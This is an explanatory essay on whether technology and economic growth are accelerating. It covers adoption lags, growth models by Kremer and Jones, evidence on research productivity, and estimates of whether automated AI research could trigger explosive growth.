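In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also used milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. He combined fifteen lists by different authors to avoid relying on his own judgement.

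But different authors can share a bias towards recent events. Suppose important inventions had arrived at a constant rate throughout history, and doubling an invention's age halved the chance that people would list it. Their lists would contain as many inventions from 50 to 100 years ago as from 5,000 to 10,000 years ago. The listed inventions would follow a straight line on Kurzweil's plot, even though invention had not accelerated.

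The line also implies that infinitely many milestones have already happened, which Kurzweil doesn't believe. If the wait for the next milestone is always half the time between the last one and the present, milestones occur 1,000 years ago, 500 years ago, 250 years ago and so on without end. This is a hyperbola whose singularity is the day someone draws the plot, so a similar list compiled in 1900 would have put the singularity in 1900. The line also conflicts with Kurzweil's own law, which describes a curve with no singularity.

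### Inventions per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2005. He divided the number of important innovations in each period by world population and argued that invention per person had peaked in the nineteenth century. He took his list of innovations from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, whose work Paradiso also used.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The next table shows Paradiso's counts divided by the average of world population at the start and end of each decade.

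| Decade | Major inventions | World population | Inventions per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 26 | 3.4 billion | 7.8 |
| 1970s | 25 | 4.1 billion | 6.2 |
| 1980s | 37 | 4.9 billion | 7.6 |
| 1990s | 45 | 5.8 billion | 7.8 |

Paradiso's count of inventions grew in proportion to the population between the 1960s and the 1990s, so the number of inventions per person did not rise.

The total number of inventions is a better guide to how fast technology is arriving than the number per person, because new technology is available to everyone. The number per person is a rough guide to how hard inventions are to find. If it fell, technology would need a growing population just to keep up its pace.

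Huebner's evidence for such a decline is weak, though. World population was nearly four times as large in the 1990s as in the 1890s. To keep his measure constant, a reference book would have to list nearly four times as many innovations for the later decade, and few editors would give it that much space.

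## Are new technologies adopted faster than old ones?

New technologies generally reach countries sooner after their invention than old ones did. The delay between invention and arrival has been shrinking for two centuries, at about the same pace before and after 1950. But newer technologies don't always spread faster once they arrive. Radio spread through American homes in the 1920s and 1930s about as quickly as the smartphone spread eighty years later.

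### What faster adoption would look like

The share of households or companies using a technology usually follows an S-curve. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest. Because every such curve levels off, only a comparison between technologies can show whether adoption has become faster.

Later technologies could arrive sooner after their invention (a shorter adoption lag), spread faster once they arrive (a steeper curve), or both. If k is the growth rate at the start of an S-curve, adoption takes about 4.4/k years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. That is 22 years if k is 20% a year, and 11 years if it is 40%.

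### How long technologies take to arrive

The best-known estimates of adoption lags come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries, and finds that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew later. In their model, a technology is a series of improved versions. The first few versions to reach a country greatly expand what people can do with it, and later ones add less. Apart from the effects of income and a steady trend, use should grow at a rate proportional to 1 divided by the years since the technology arrived, so growth is fast at first and then slows. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country but is steady in another,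 the first country probably started later.

A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn estimates that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates don't mark the first ships, since Japan had steamships in the 1850s. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method estimated that the country adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn kept the 836 estimates that were plausible and reasonably precise.

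In the draft, the gap between invention and arrival is 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. The trend is almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

Part of this trend could come from the data, because recent inventions have not had time to show long lags. The data end in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn required more than ten years of figures for each country. They date the internet to 1983, so the longest lag they could observe for it was about ten years, and countries that got it later were left out. But this problem barely affects nineteenth-century technologies, and their lags were already shrinking.

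*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends this work to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of its estimates.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
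| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies spread quickly, but solar power and electric cars took about as long as the telephone and the petrol car. These times also depend heavily on the chosen invention date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the roads before 1900. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, which leaves out the years of development.

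They also find that adoption lags have shortened much faster for technologies invented since 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% for earlier technologies. The faster rate is based entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, which are three generations of the same technology, and operators could often put new equipment on masts they already had.

### Arrival and widespread use

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) distinguish arrival from widespread use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compare a Western group that includes Japan with the rest of the world.

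According to the trend lines in Comin and Mestieri's 2017 manuscript, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For one invented in 2000, the lags would be about 9 and 12 years. The gap between the two groups shrank from 42 years to about three.

The gap in intensity of use between the West and other countries, however, is wider for newer technologies. Intensity of use is the amount of a technology that a country uses in the long run, after adjusting for its income. On the trend line, intensity outside the West falls from about 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820 to about 22% for one from 2000.

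These results are compatible because arrival requires much less than widespread use. The telephone arrives in a country once the capital has an exchange, but most people can have one only if companies run lines across the country and households can pay for the service. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged, but they do estimate how much adoption affected incomes. Average income in the West rose from 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and they find that differences in adoption account for about three quarters of that increase. Adoption lags contributed more to the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use contributed more in the twentieth.

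Fink and colleagues see signs that this divergence has ended, since developing countries score about as high as rich ones on 3G and higher on 4G. However, their mobile network figures include everyone who lives within range of a signal, even people without a phone, so the figures reflect where networks have arrived more than how much people use them.

For containment, a technology's arrival date matters most when a few users could do great harm, while how intensively it is used matters more when the harm depends on the number of users, as with pollution from cars.

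### Six technologies in American homes

Household data let us compare how steep the curves are. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) combines many of these records since 1860, and Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) uses them to calculate how long some technologies took to go from about 10% of households to 90%. The available figures for the other technologies in the next table start or end at different shares, so the last column uses the S-curve formula, with a ceiling of 100%, to convert all the figures to the same range.

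| Technology | Recorded rise | Years taken | 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 10% to 90% | 66 | 66 years |
| Electricity | 35% to 68% | 9 (1920–1929) | 29 years |
| Radio | 10% to 82% | 13 (1925–1938) | 15 years |
| Colour television | 10% to 90% | 19 | 19 years |
| Internet | 10% to 88% | 23 | 24 years |
| Smartphone | 35% to 81% | 8 (2011–2019) | 17 years |

The electricity figures come from Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, the internet figures from the P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time*, and the 1938 figure for radio from a trade magazine reproduced in *1938 U.S. Radio Census* (2018). The smartphone figures come from Pew Research Center surveys and count adults rather than households. A difference of two or three years between technologies is therefore too small to mean much.

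The smartphone spread far faster than the telephone, but no faster than radio. The speed of adoption seems to depend more on what households needed before they could use a technology than on when it appeared. A telephone required a wire to every home and a monthly payment, and many families gave theirs up during the Great Depression. A radio required only a set, because one transmitter could reach a whole region.

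Electricity shows how much a missing network can slow adoption. It spread quickly through cities in the 1920s, but only 9% of farms had it in 1929. *U.S. Smartphone Penetration hit 90% 10x Faster than Flush Toilets* (Toll, 2019) gives 50 years for electricity to reach 90% of the country, compared with the 29 years implied by its pace in the 1920s.

### The trouble with "time to 50 million users"

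Radio, television and the internet each reached 50 million people between their fifth and tenth years, according to the summary of Hannemyr's *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003) in Branding Strategy Insider's *Brand Marketing And The Illusion Of Faster* (2013). Hannemyr traced the popular claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet four, and checked it against historical audience data. Hannemyr later complained that an article in a leading computing journal had cited the paper as proof of the opposite conclusion.

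The radio figure is easy to check. Regular broadcasting in the United States began in 1920, and 13.75 million households had a radio in 1930, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The average household had about four people, so radio had more than 50 million potential listeners within ten years.

Even with correct dates, a fixed number of users is a poor measure of adoption speed because populations grow. Fifty million people was about the entire US population in 1880, shortly after the invention of the telephone, and about 40% of it in 1930. The Los Angeles Times (1997) pointed out that when American internet users passed 50 million in 1997, they were only a little over 20% of the population. A service available worldwide today needs 0.6% of the world's population to reach the same number.

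The comparison also leaves out price and existing networks. A family that bought a radio in 1925 made a major purchase, while someone who tries a free website uses a device and a connection they already pay for, yet each counts as one user.

### How fast AI is spreading

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is an extreme case of a technology that people could use without new equipment at home. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of traffic to generative AI services at launch, but about 25% a month later. For this kind of software, the delay between countries in adopting it has almost disappeared.

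The number of ChatGPT users depends on who counts as a user. Fink and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month in mid-2023, but OpenAI reported only 100 million weekly users that November. Many people had probably tried it once or twice without making it a habit.

OpenAI's count of weekly users rose to 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. At that rate it would have reached about 1.2 billion by late February 2026, but OpenAI then reported just over 900 million. The slowdown is consistent with an S-curve for a product that already reaches about a tenth of humanity, but a few months of rounded company figures can't show where the number of users will level off.

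Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of companies using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in September 2023 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, since a company that uses AI only for marketing or bookkeeping could now answer yes. Joining the two series would therefore overstate how fast adoption grew.

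These figures also count a company that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has reorganised its work around it. As with the telephone, a technology can arrive in many places but be used much more in some than in others. The figures cover only the use of AI, not the ability to build it, which spreads separately through rival developers and open models.

### Why shorter lags are a one-time gain

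Shorter lags bring a country closer to the technological frontier, but they don't make the frontier move faster. In Comin and Hobijn's model, each year of lag lowers a country's output per person by about 2%, so cutting the average lag from 45 years to 10 would double output. Spread over a century, that would add about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth, a large effect. But removing the last ten years of lag would raise output by only about 22%, and no further gains could come from faster adoption.

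The arrival of new technologies would also speed up only temporarily. Suppose inventors produce one major technology every ten years, and the lag between invention and arrival in a typical country shrinks by 4.3 years with each one. The country then receives a new technology every 5.7 years. That interval stays constant, whereas under explosive growth it would keep shrinking. Once the lag reaches zero, new technologies arrive every ten years again.

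Faster adoption could still lead to explosive growth if it also sped up invention. Each network makes the next technology easier to spread, and researchers who get new tools and ideas sooner might discover more. But adoption lags did not shorten faster after 1950 than before, and productivity in the richest countries did not accelerate, which suggests that this feedback was not strong over the last century.

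Existing infrastructure also speeds adoption only for technologies that can use it. A chatbot can reach a new country in a day because people there already have phones and internet connections. A household robot would have to spread more like the car did, as factories built the machines and families became able to afford them.

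## Why did economic growth stop accelerating?

The leading explanation combines two changes. People in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. New ideas also became harder to find, so it took more and more researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. The fall in births is well documented, but economists disagree about whether ideas have become harder to find.

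### How ideas and population fed each other

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper used a regression to show hyperbolic growth in world population and offered a reason for it. In his model, population grows until most people live near subsistence, so a better plough raises the population rather than living standards. Each person has the same small chance of discovering something useful, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries.

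Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a discovery doesn't become less useful to each person as the population grows. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of a carmaker opening a second factory. The company needs twice as many workers and machines, but it can reuse the designs and the idea of an assembly line.

Together, these assumptions create the ideas feedback loop. More ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. Suppose a million people improve technology by 0.1% a year, and population rises in proportion to technology.

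| Population | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 500 years |
| 2 million | 0.2% | 250 years |
| 4 million | 0.4% | 125 years |
| 8 million | 0.8% | 63 years |

At a constant 0.1% a year, the first doubling would take almost 700 years. It takes only 500 because the growth rate rises. This growth path is the hyperbola with B = 1, and its singularity is 1,000 years after the start.

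### The demographic transition

Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880. Around then, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became better off, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then raised living standards instead of population. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s because poorer countries made the transition later, but those countries did little of the research that advanced the technological frontier.

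Extra output could still pay for more machines, which produce more output, but Davidson argues that this loop was too weak to keep growth accelerating. If the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the last, because the workers are eventually fully occupied with the machines they already run.

The timing of the demographic transition fits America's steady growth since 1870, but the transition can't explain that steadiness by itself. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, whatever makes the population grow. If population had risen by 1% a year for reasons unrelated to output, a growth rate of 2% in 1900 would have become 4% by 1970 and about 7% today.

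### What steady growth requires

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that each improvement in technology makes further growth harder to achieve. The ideas equation expresses this:

dA/dt = E^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and E is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as many, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

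g = E^λ·A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the same growth equation as before, with B equal to −β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three cases:

- If β is below 0, existing technology helps researchers so much that growth accelerates even if their number stays the same.
- If β is exactly 0, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth. The economist Paul Romer assumed this in an influential model from 1990.
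- If β is above 0, growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. At β = 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to technology every year, which gives Philippon's straight line.

For growth to stay constant when β is above 0, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, then E^λ grows at λn. Since technology grows at g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives the steady growth rate:

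g = λn/β

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year. Growth tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster for a while, the difficulty of further progress rises faster than the number of researchers, so growth slows again. If technology grows more slowly, the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, and growth recovers. Steady growth therefore doesn't depend on a coincidence, as it does in Romer's model.

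Economists call Jones's model semi-endogenous because researchers within the model produce growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. If a government doubled the share of workers in research, it would permanently raise the level of technology but only temporarily raise its growth rate. In Romer's model, the same change would raise the growth rate permanently.

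### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They rarely had a good count of researchers, so they estimated the number by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates. This also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who usually earn less.

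Moore's law is their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. With a narrower definition of chip research, it took eight times as much.

Bloom and colleagues also studied crop yields, medicine and individual companies. The table shows some of their results, with a range where they used more than one measure of research.

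| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 2.5 to −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | none given |
| Heart disease treatment | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | none given |

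In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the increase in research effort, since slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At this rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have a much lower β. This is because β measures how much harder growth becomes for a given amount of progress, and chips progressed extremely fast. If λ is 1, the chip industry needed only about 15% more researchers to keep up the pace each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled, while the American economy needed more than ten times as many researchers each time its TFP doubled.

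The size of the decline depends partly on how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They treat it as an improvement of a fixed percentage, and acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The decline is smaller when measured in absolute gains, because TFP has roughly quadrupled since the 1930s on the figures Philippon uses, but the absolute gain per researcher still fell about tenfold.

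The estimate of 3.4 for β is less certain than the decline. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, but their data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5, β would be about 1.7. Their measure of American research also includes spending on software, books and films, and leaves out foreign research that American companies use.

A ratio this low is also hard to reconcile with acceleration before 1900. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology eventually supported 3% more people in a farming society, as a standard model roughly implies if land accounts for a third of output. A population ten times as large would have ten times as many potential inventors, but its better technology would make growth almost 14 times as hard, so the ideas feedback loop would have slowed down instead of speeding up. Either ideas have been getting harder to find more quickly in modern times, or a rising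 share of people spent time on invention, or the estimate for the modern economy is too pessimistic.

### Are growth and ideas the same thing?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of new ideas from growth. But growth could also slow because good ideas fail to spread. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stop rising, and Bloom and colleagues would measure a fall in research productivity even though the breeders were as inventive as ever.

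Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues try to separate the two in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They linked patents to the 1977–2021 records of nearly all private American employers to test whether research spending still leads to patents, and whether patents still go with higher productivity.

Research spending remained linked to patents, and patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s it obtained about 4.8% more. Patents also became a better predictor of growth. A company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in the late 1970s, and 3.7 points more in the 2010s. These are correlations, so they don't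 prove that the patents caused the growth.

Because a rise in patents could come from trivial ones, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, which they defined as patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to Asterisk's account of the 2025 version, companies produced three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, also concludes that ideas are not getting harder to find.

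The decline was in the part of growth that patents, company size and company age could not predict. That part rose until the early 1990s and then fell. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets no longer rewarding the best companies with a larger share of sales, and cites research that found weaker companies had stopped catching up with the leaders.

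This is a serious challenge to a high β, but a weaker one to the claim that β is above 0. In the ideas equation, if λ is 1, each researcher adds an amount to A proportional to A^(1−β). If β is 0.5 and technology quadruples, each researcher adds twice as much to technology as before but only half as much to its growth rate. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, rising patents per dollar therefore count against a β above 1 but are compatible with one between 0 and 1. They suggest that β is zero or negative only if each patent instead raises technology by a fixed percentage.

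The two studies also overlap for only part of the century. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the decline took place before 1977, and Fort and colleagues have no data from that period.

Worse markets could help explain the recent slowdown. But if β were 0 and λ were 1, a 23-fold increase in research would have made growth 23 times as fast, unless some other obstacle grew at nearly the same rate for eighty years. Jones's model is a simpler explanation of why growth did not accelerate, even if Bloom and colleagues have overestimated β.

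### One-time inventions, limited resources and assumed growth

Robert Gordon argues that growth is slow because the most valuable inventions, such as clean water and electric light for cities, can happen only once. His explanation fits the mid-century wave in American productivity. According to Bloom and colleagues, Gordon expects productivity growth to return at best to its slow pace of 1973 to 1996.

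Gordon's account resembles Jones's, but in Jones's model adding researchers can make up for problems getting harder. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, American research effort grew by about 5% a year between the 1930s and the 1980s, but by only about 2.5% a year from then to the 2000s. With λ = 1 and β = 3.4, this slowdown would eventually reduce TFP growth from about 1.5% to 0.7%. However, productivity growth began to slow in the early 1970s, and averages over several decades can't show whether research slowed first. Gordon's theory explains the timing better, but it gives no way to predict how valuable the next group of inventions will be.

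Limits on land, energy and other resources could also stop growth from accelerating. They helped keep incomes near subsistence before the industrial revolution, and the 1973 oil crisis came at about the end of the post-war boom. But growth did not return to its earlier rate after oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the long-run costs of coal and solar power do not suggest that energy has become steadily scarcer.

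The decline in births also followed the opposite pattern from the one a shortage would normally cause, since population growth slowed first in the richest countries, where people had the most to eat. Roodman warns that environmental damage could still cause an economic collapse, but that wouldn't explain why growth levelled off in the twentieth century.

Many economic forecasters avoid the question by assuming steady growth. They use versions of a model by Robert Solow in which companies invest part of their output in machines. Because each extra machine adds less than the one before, investment alone cannot keep output per person growing. Long-run growth comes from technology, and forecasters choose its growth rate. Davidson examined papers with forecasts to 2100 and found that most chose the rate this way and took future population from sources such as the United Nations. Such models can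 describe the last century well, but that is not evidence that technology will keep growing at the same rate.

### What happens if population stops growing?

These explanations lead to different expectations for a world whose population no longer grows.

| Explanation | Output per person if population stops growing |
|---|---|
| Jones's semi-endogenous model | Growth fades once the share of people in research stops rising |
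| Romer's model (β = 0) | Growth continues at a constant rate if the number of researchers stays the same |
| Gordon's one-time inventions | Growth depends on the next inventions more than on population |
| Resource limits | Growth could rise as pressure on resources eases |
| Solow's model | Growth continues at whatever rate the forecaster assumes for technology |

In Jones's model, economic growth may already come more from temporary changes than from population growth. The American population has grown by about 1% a year since 1950, far more slowly than research effort. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) attributes more than three quarters of economic growth since then to rising education and a rising share of resources going to research. Neither can rise forever, so economic growth would eventually slow even if the population kept growing at its current rate.

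How quickly growth would slow depends on β. If β is 3.4, λ is 1 and technology now grows by 1% a year, then with a constant number of researchers the growth rate would halve in about 30 years. After a century, technology would be only about 55% more advanced, compared with 170% if growth stayed at 1% a year. If β were 1.7 and λ were 0.5, the growth rate would take twice as long to halve.

A shrinking population would be worse. According to slides by Charles Jones (2022), women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, all future research would add up to only 100 years at today's level. With β at 3.4, technology would never advance more than about 55% beyond its current level. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) shows that in standard models of this kind,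 living standards stagnate as the population dwindles, and even the best population policy can fail to prevent this if governments introduce it too late.

Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible for the same reason. But Fernald and Jones point out that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the number of researchers growing quickly for another few decades. Machines that can do research would also add to E, even if the number of people falls.

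## Could automated research make growth accelerate again?

Automated research could make growth accelerate again if each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement requires. Some estimates imply that AI software meets this condition, and others that it doesn't. For growth to accelerate across the whole economy, machines would also have to take over most other kinds of work, and economists disagree about how much the tasks left to people would slow growth.

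### When machines supply the research effort

In Jones's model, steady growth depends on a rising number of human researchers. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of the research on AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. If the amount of computing power is fixed, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort E equals k·A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the ideas equation gives

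dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = k^λ·A^(λ−β)

This is again the basic growth equation, now with B equal to λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, is exponential if they are equal, and fades if β is larger. The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take in each case if the first took 4.5 months.

| λ − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
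|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| −0.2 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 13.6 months |

A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automated research slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

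### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast such an acceleration could be. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39.

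Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The formula for the time left to a singularity gives the same answer. The curve would reach infinity after about 19 months, and its growth rate would be ten times higher when a tenth of that time remained.

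By then, the software would be about 370 times as efficient as at the start. That is a large improvement, but it has a precedent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

The 17-month estimate depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the number of discoveries. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below. The data determine the ratio of λ to β better than they determine either number alone. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

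The ratio is uncertain. For two of the three fields, its 90% range extends below 1, where growth would fade. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. But they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise the ratio.

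This calculation leaves out the sudden increase in research effort that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Such a workforce would temporarily speed up progress even if β were larger than λ.

### From software to the whole economy

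Davidson argued in 2021 that growth of the whole economy could exceed the 30% threshold, because AI could restore the ideas feedback loop that the demographic transition ended. If machines can do everything workers do, extra output can again pay for extra workers, because factories can build more machines.

A simplified model shows why this matters so much. When machines do all the work, output depends only on their number and productivity:

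Y = A·K

Here K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI, and A is the output per unit of K. If society invests a share i of its output, K grows at a rate of i·A, minus the rate at which machines wear out. If A is constant, growth is exponential, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model. But if research keeps raising A, the growth rate rises too, and growth becomes explosive.

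If 20% of output is invested and 10% of machines wear out each year, each dollar of machines would have to produce two dollars of output a year for growth to reach the 30% threshold. Rich countries today produce roughly 30 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and people still do most of the work. The machines would therefore have to be very capable and very cheap.

Growth accelerates in this model even if β is 3.4, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy. Research effort rises as society builds more machines, so it can keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The condition that λ must exceed β applies only when computing power is fixed. If land and other fixed resources account for a share ρ of output, the condition for acceleration becomes λ/β > ρ. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, λ/β is about 0.29, so growth would still accelerate if these resources accounted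 for 10% of output, but not 40%.

In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not be. This limits any forecast that starts with software. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI far better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still need time for experiments and companies would still have to build supply chains.

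Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but not certain. His argument has strong theoretical support, since standard growth models predict acceleration when machines replace all labour. It is weaker as a forecast for the next few years, because it depends heavily on machines replacing *all* labour, including physical work.

### Feedback between different kinds of research

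Software research could accelerate with help from other fields even if it would not do so alone. Davidson and colleagues model several fields in which discoveries in one help research in the others, and they include the extra research that a larger economy can fund. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software discovery by 0.8% and chip discovery by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip discovery by 0.8% and software discovery by 0.3%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is above 1, so both accelerate.

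In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The six years are counted from the start of the simulation, when software research is already fully automated, so the result does not predict when that automation will happen.

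Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, so these odds are not independent support for his models. The odds are higher for the slower loops. A company can use new software almost immediately, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

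### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether today's AI meets the condition for acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Growth accelerates only if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The data suggest that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so they set the link from effort to efficiency at 1. They estimate the link from efficiency to capability at 6.5. The three links must multiply to at least 1, so the last one, from capability back to research effort, must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least about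 15%.

Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the best publicly available version of Anthropic's Claude gained 16 points. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To meet the condition, it would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

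However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. AI had almost no effect on engineers' productivity at the start of the period, so the latest points probably added more than the first ones. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the next year and a half than about the past year and a half.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become much better at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at running a business or caring for patients. The narrow skills would be enough to sustain the software loop, so software could advance explosively while economic growth barely changed.

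### Two conditions instead of one

The simple condition that λ must exceed β assumes that many mediocre researchers are equivalent to a few excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, and more of one can't make up for too little of the other.

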